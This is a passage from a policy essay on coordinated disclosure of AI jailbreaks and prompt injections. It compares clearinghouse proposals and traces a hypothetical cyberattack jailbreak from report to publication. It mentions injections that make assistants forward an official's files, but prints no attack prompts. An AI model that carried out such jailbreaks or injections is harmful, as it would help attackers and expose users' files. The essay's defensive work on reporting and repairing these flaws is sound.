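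The promise seems to protect evaluators to whom a developer has given access. It may therefore do little for people who have only an ordinary account, who need the protection most.

### How the proposals differ

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes. People who find flaws would report them in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour for people who followed those rules. A coordination centre would pass reports to every developer, deploying company or public body that needed them. The proposal covers flaws of all kinds, including bias and privacy failures.

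Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on jailbreaks that could contribute to serious attacks. They want the narrower confidentiality agreements described earlier, as well as a third-party clearinghouse that accepts reports all year and grades them on one scale. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also pay finders from a fund that the developers contribute to, and publish how long each model's repairs take. Because the fund is shared, the finder of a transferable flaw would not have to choose the developer that pays best.

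The two proposals conflict on whether submitters should have to identify themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check who submitters are, because it would handle dangerous material. CISA lets people report through VINCE under an unidentifiable name, which helps finders who fear a lawsuit. A clearinghouse could meet both needs by accepting anonymous reports but checking the identity of anyone who wants a reward or access to other people's findings.

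Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum can already exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum, so a warning can reach most of the big American developers quickly. But xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, and an outside finder cannot submit a report through the agreement or see what happens to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

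In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute make a more cautious proposal, that developers adapt vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover ways around safeguards. They recommend that a programme have a clear scope and that its reports be easy to track and reproduce. They also recommend that developers test their own safeguards first, since otherwise they will receive more reports than they can handle. This is sound advice for an individual company, and a clearinghouse would still need competent people at each developer to receive its warnings. It helps less with transferable flaws, because a well-run programme at one company does not oblige anyone to tell other developers.

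### One flaw from intake to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets three hosted models and one open-weight model to help with cyberattacks, and that the embargo lasts 90 days.

On the first day, the researcher fills in one form and names the four models. The clearinghouse assigns a case number and checks whether it already has a similar report. If so, it links the two reports and keeps both.

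Analysts next run the attack many times on each model, with the developers' permission. It might succeed in 30 per cent of attempts on one hosted model and 3 per cent on another. The second model's developer might have closed the report as unreproducible if it had received it directly. The analysts also grade the four models together, so that no developer can dismiss the flaw on the grounds that its competitors share it.

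By the fourth day, each of the four developers has the full method. Companies that have built agents on the models get a shorter warning without the method. Government bodies receive the severity rating, the test results and the repair plan.

Developers that host their own models can each deploy a repair when it is ready. Unlike an early software patch, a retrained classifier on a developer's own servers reveals little about the flaw to attackers, because outsiders see only that some requests no longer work. The analysts test each repair with the reported wording and new variants of it.

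Suppose two developers have good partial repairs after three weeks, about as long as Anthropic needed for Claude Fable 5, and the third never answers. CISA may publish a vulnerability as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact an unresponsive vendor. The clearinghouse could make the same threat, but it would name the model and the type of help it gives without publishing the prompt. The open-weight developer releases a more resistant version and warns the companies that host the old one.

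On day 90, the clearinghouse publishes an advisory that names the affected models and gives the method's success rates against them before and after repair. The researcher gets credit and a reward. If variants of the method still succeed often, its full details stay confidential, subject to review every 90 days, but the public knows that the flaw exists.

### A store of working jailbreaks

A clearinghouse would hold in one place the information that attackers now have to steal from many companies. Moussouris calls a central collection of unpatched software vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries". According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration launched Gold Eagle without saying how it would protect sensitive data.

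A clearinghouse adds a modest risk for any one flaw. If four developers hold the method and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 3.9 per cent. Adding a clearinghouse with the same chance raises it to 4.9 per cent. But an intruder who broke into the clearinghouse would get every method it held. If it receives 200 methods a year and keeps each for a year, it holds 200 at any time. Deleting each one after 30 days, once the developers have their own copies, would reduce that to about 16.

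Quick deletion conflicts with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's suggestion that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets for training classifiers. These datasets would be valuable to defenders, but they would also be a permanent library of attacks. It would be safer for the clearinghouse to send each developer a few examples and let the developer generate variations on its own computers. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few examples can help a great deal.

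### Governments that keep flaws or act too soon

A government that receives reports of flaws may want to exploit the flaws they describe. The June order gives the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, a role in setting up the clearinghouse. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within 48 hours. In *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that these reports also reach bodies connected with China's Ministry of State Security.

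Intelligence agencies would have little use for most jailbreaks, since they can build or download a model without safeguards. But they could use a prompt injection that makes an assistant forward a foreign official's files, and might well prefer that nobody repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose sending the method to developers at the same time as governments, which removes most of this danger because an agency can't hide a flaw from a developer who already knows about it. Governments would often need only the rating and the repair plan anyway.

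The opposite worry is that a government will act before anyone has assessed the report. Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Developers may therefore hesitate to join any clearinghouse that alerts officials on the first day.

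More openness from the government would help. In September 2026 the White House had still not published its framework for testing new models before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of those tests. Developers would have some protection if a written rule required CAISI to try to reproduce a finding before officials restrict a model, except when an attack is under way. For a jailbreak like Amazon's, this would delay the government by a few days at most.

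Trust also depends on who runs the clearinghouse. Moussouris points out that researchers and vendors have worked with CERT/CC for decades, while the Treasury has neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate disclosure. For jailbreaks, this is a good argument for putting CERT/CC or a similar body in charge and treating governments as recipients of reports.

### Reports as evidence in court

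Barton-Cooper and Gleave see OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a sign that developers worry about liability. The bill would limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and retreated after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start.

Existing rules give developers who report incidents some protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Legislators could go further and bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them prove by other means what the developer knew and did. Full immunity would be a mistake because a developer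 could report a dangerous flaw and leave it unrepaired at no legal risk.

A clearinghouse would also discourage developers from ignoring reports. At present, a developer can ignore an emailed report and later dispute that the right person received it. A case number and a record of delivery would make receipt much harder to dispute.

### Competitors who share information

Competition law limits agreements between rival companies but leaves room for them to share information about attacks. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by expressly protecting such sharing from antitrust and other liability. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies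 to check whether the act covers what they do in Gold Eagle. According to The Record, a senior official has said that the act makes Gold Eagle possible.

The act covers some AI flaws more clearly than others. It protects the sharing of methods for defeating a "security control", which it defines as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A prompt injection that steals files threatens confidentiality. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a bomb leaves the developer's system and data intact, so the act may not protect a company that shares the jailbreak.

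The protection may also lapse. Congress has extended the act only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate has not begun debating its own version. If Congress extends the act again, it could also add safeguards against misuse to the definition.

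Even without the act, companies face little antitrust risk when they share a jailbreak and its repair, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans. Agreeing to withdraw a feature until every company has repaired it is riskier, because competitors would be jointly restricting what they sell. An independent clearinghouse could recommend a withdrawal to each company separately and let each decide alone.

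### Developers who stay out

Joining Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the White House declined to name the companies that had joined, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). A Chinese developer is unlikely to report flaws to a body that the US Department of War helps run. Some developers of open-weight models have no security team to report them.

A developer can receive a warning without joining the clearinghouse, however. CERT/CC has always contacted vendors that never joined a program, and a finder's report is just as useful to Moonshot or DeepSeek as to OpenAI. The clearinghouse would have to decide how much to tell a developer that might leak the method of exploiting the weakness or pass it to its government. It could first share a description of the weakness and a test for whether the developer's model has it, then release the full method once the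 developer agreed to the embargo.

Developers who don't take part also make secrecy less useful, since attackers can turn to their unrepaired models. The embargo is still useful if the members' models are more capable, as hosted models have often been compared with open-weight ones. For prompt injection, it is useful regardless, because an attacker who wants the files of a company that uses Claude gains nothing from a weakness in Kimi.
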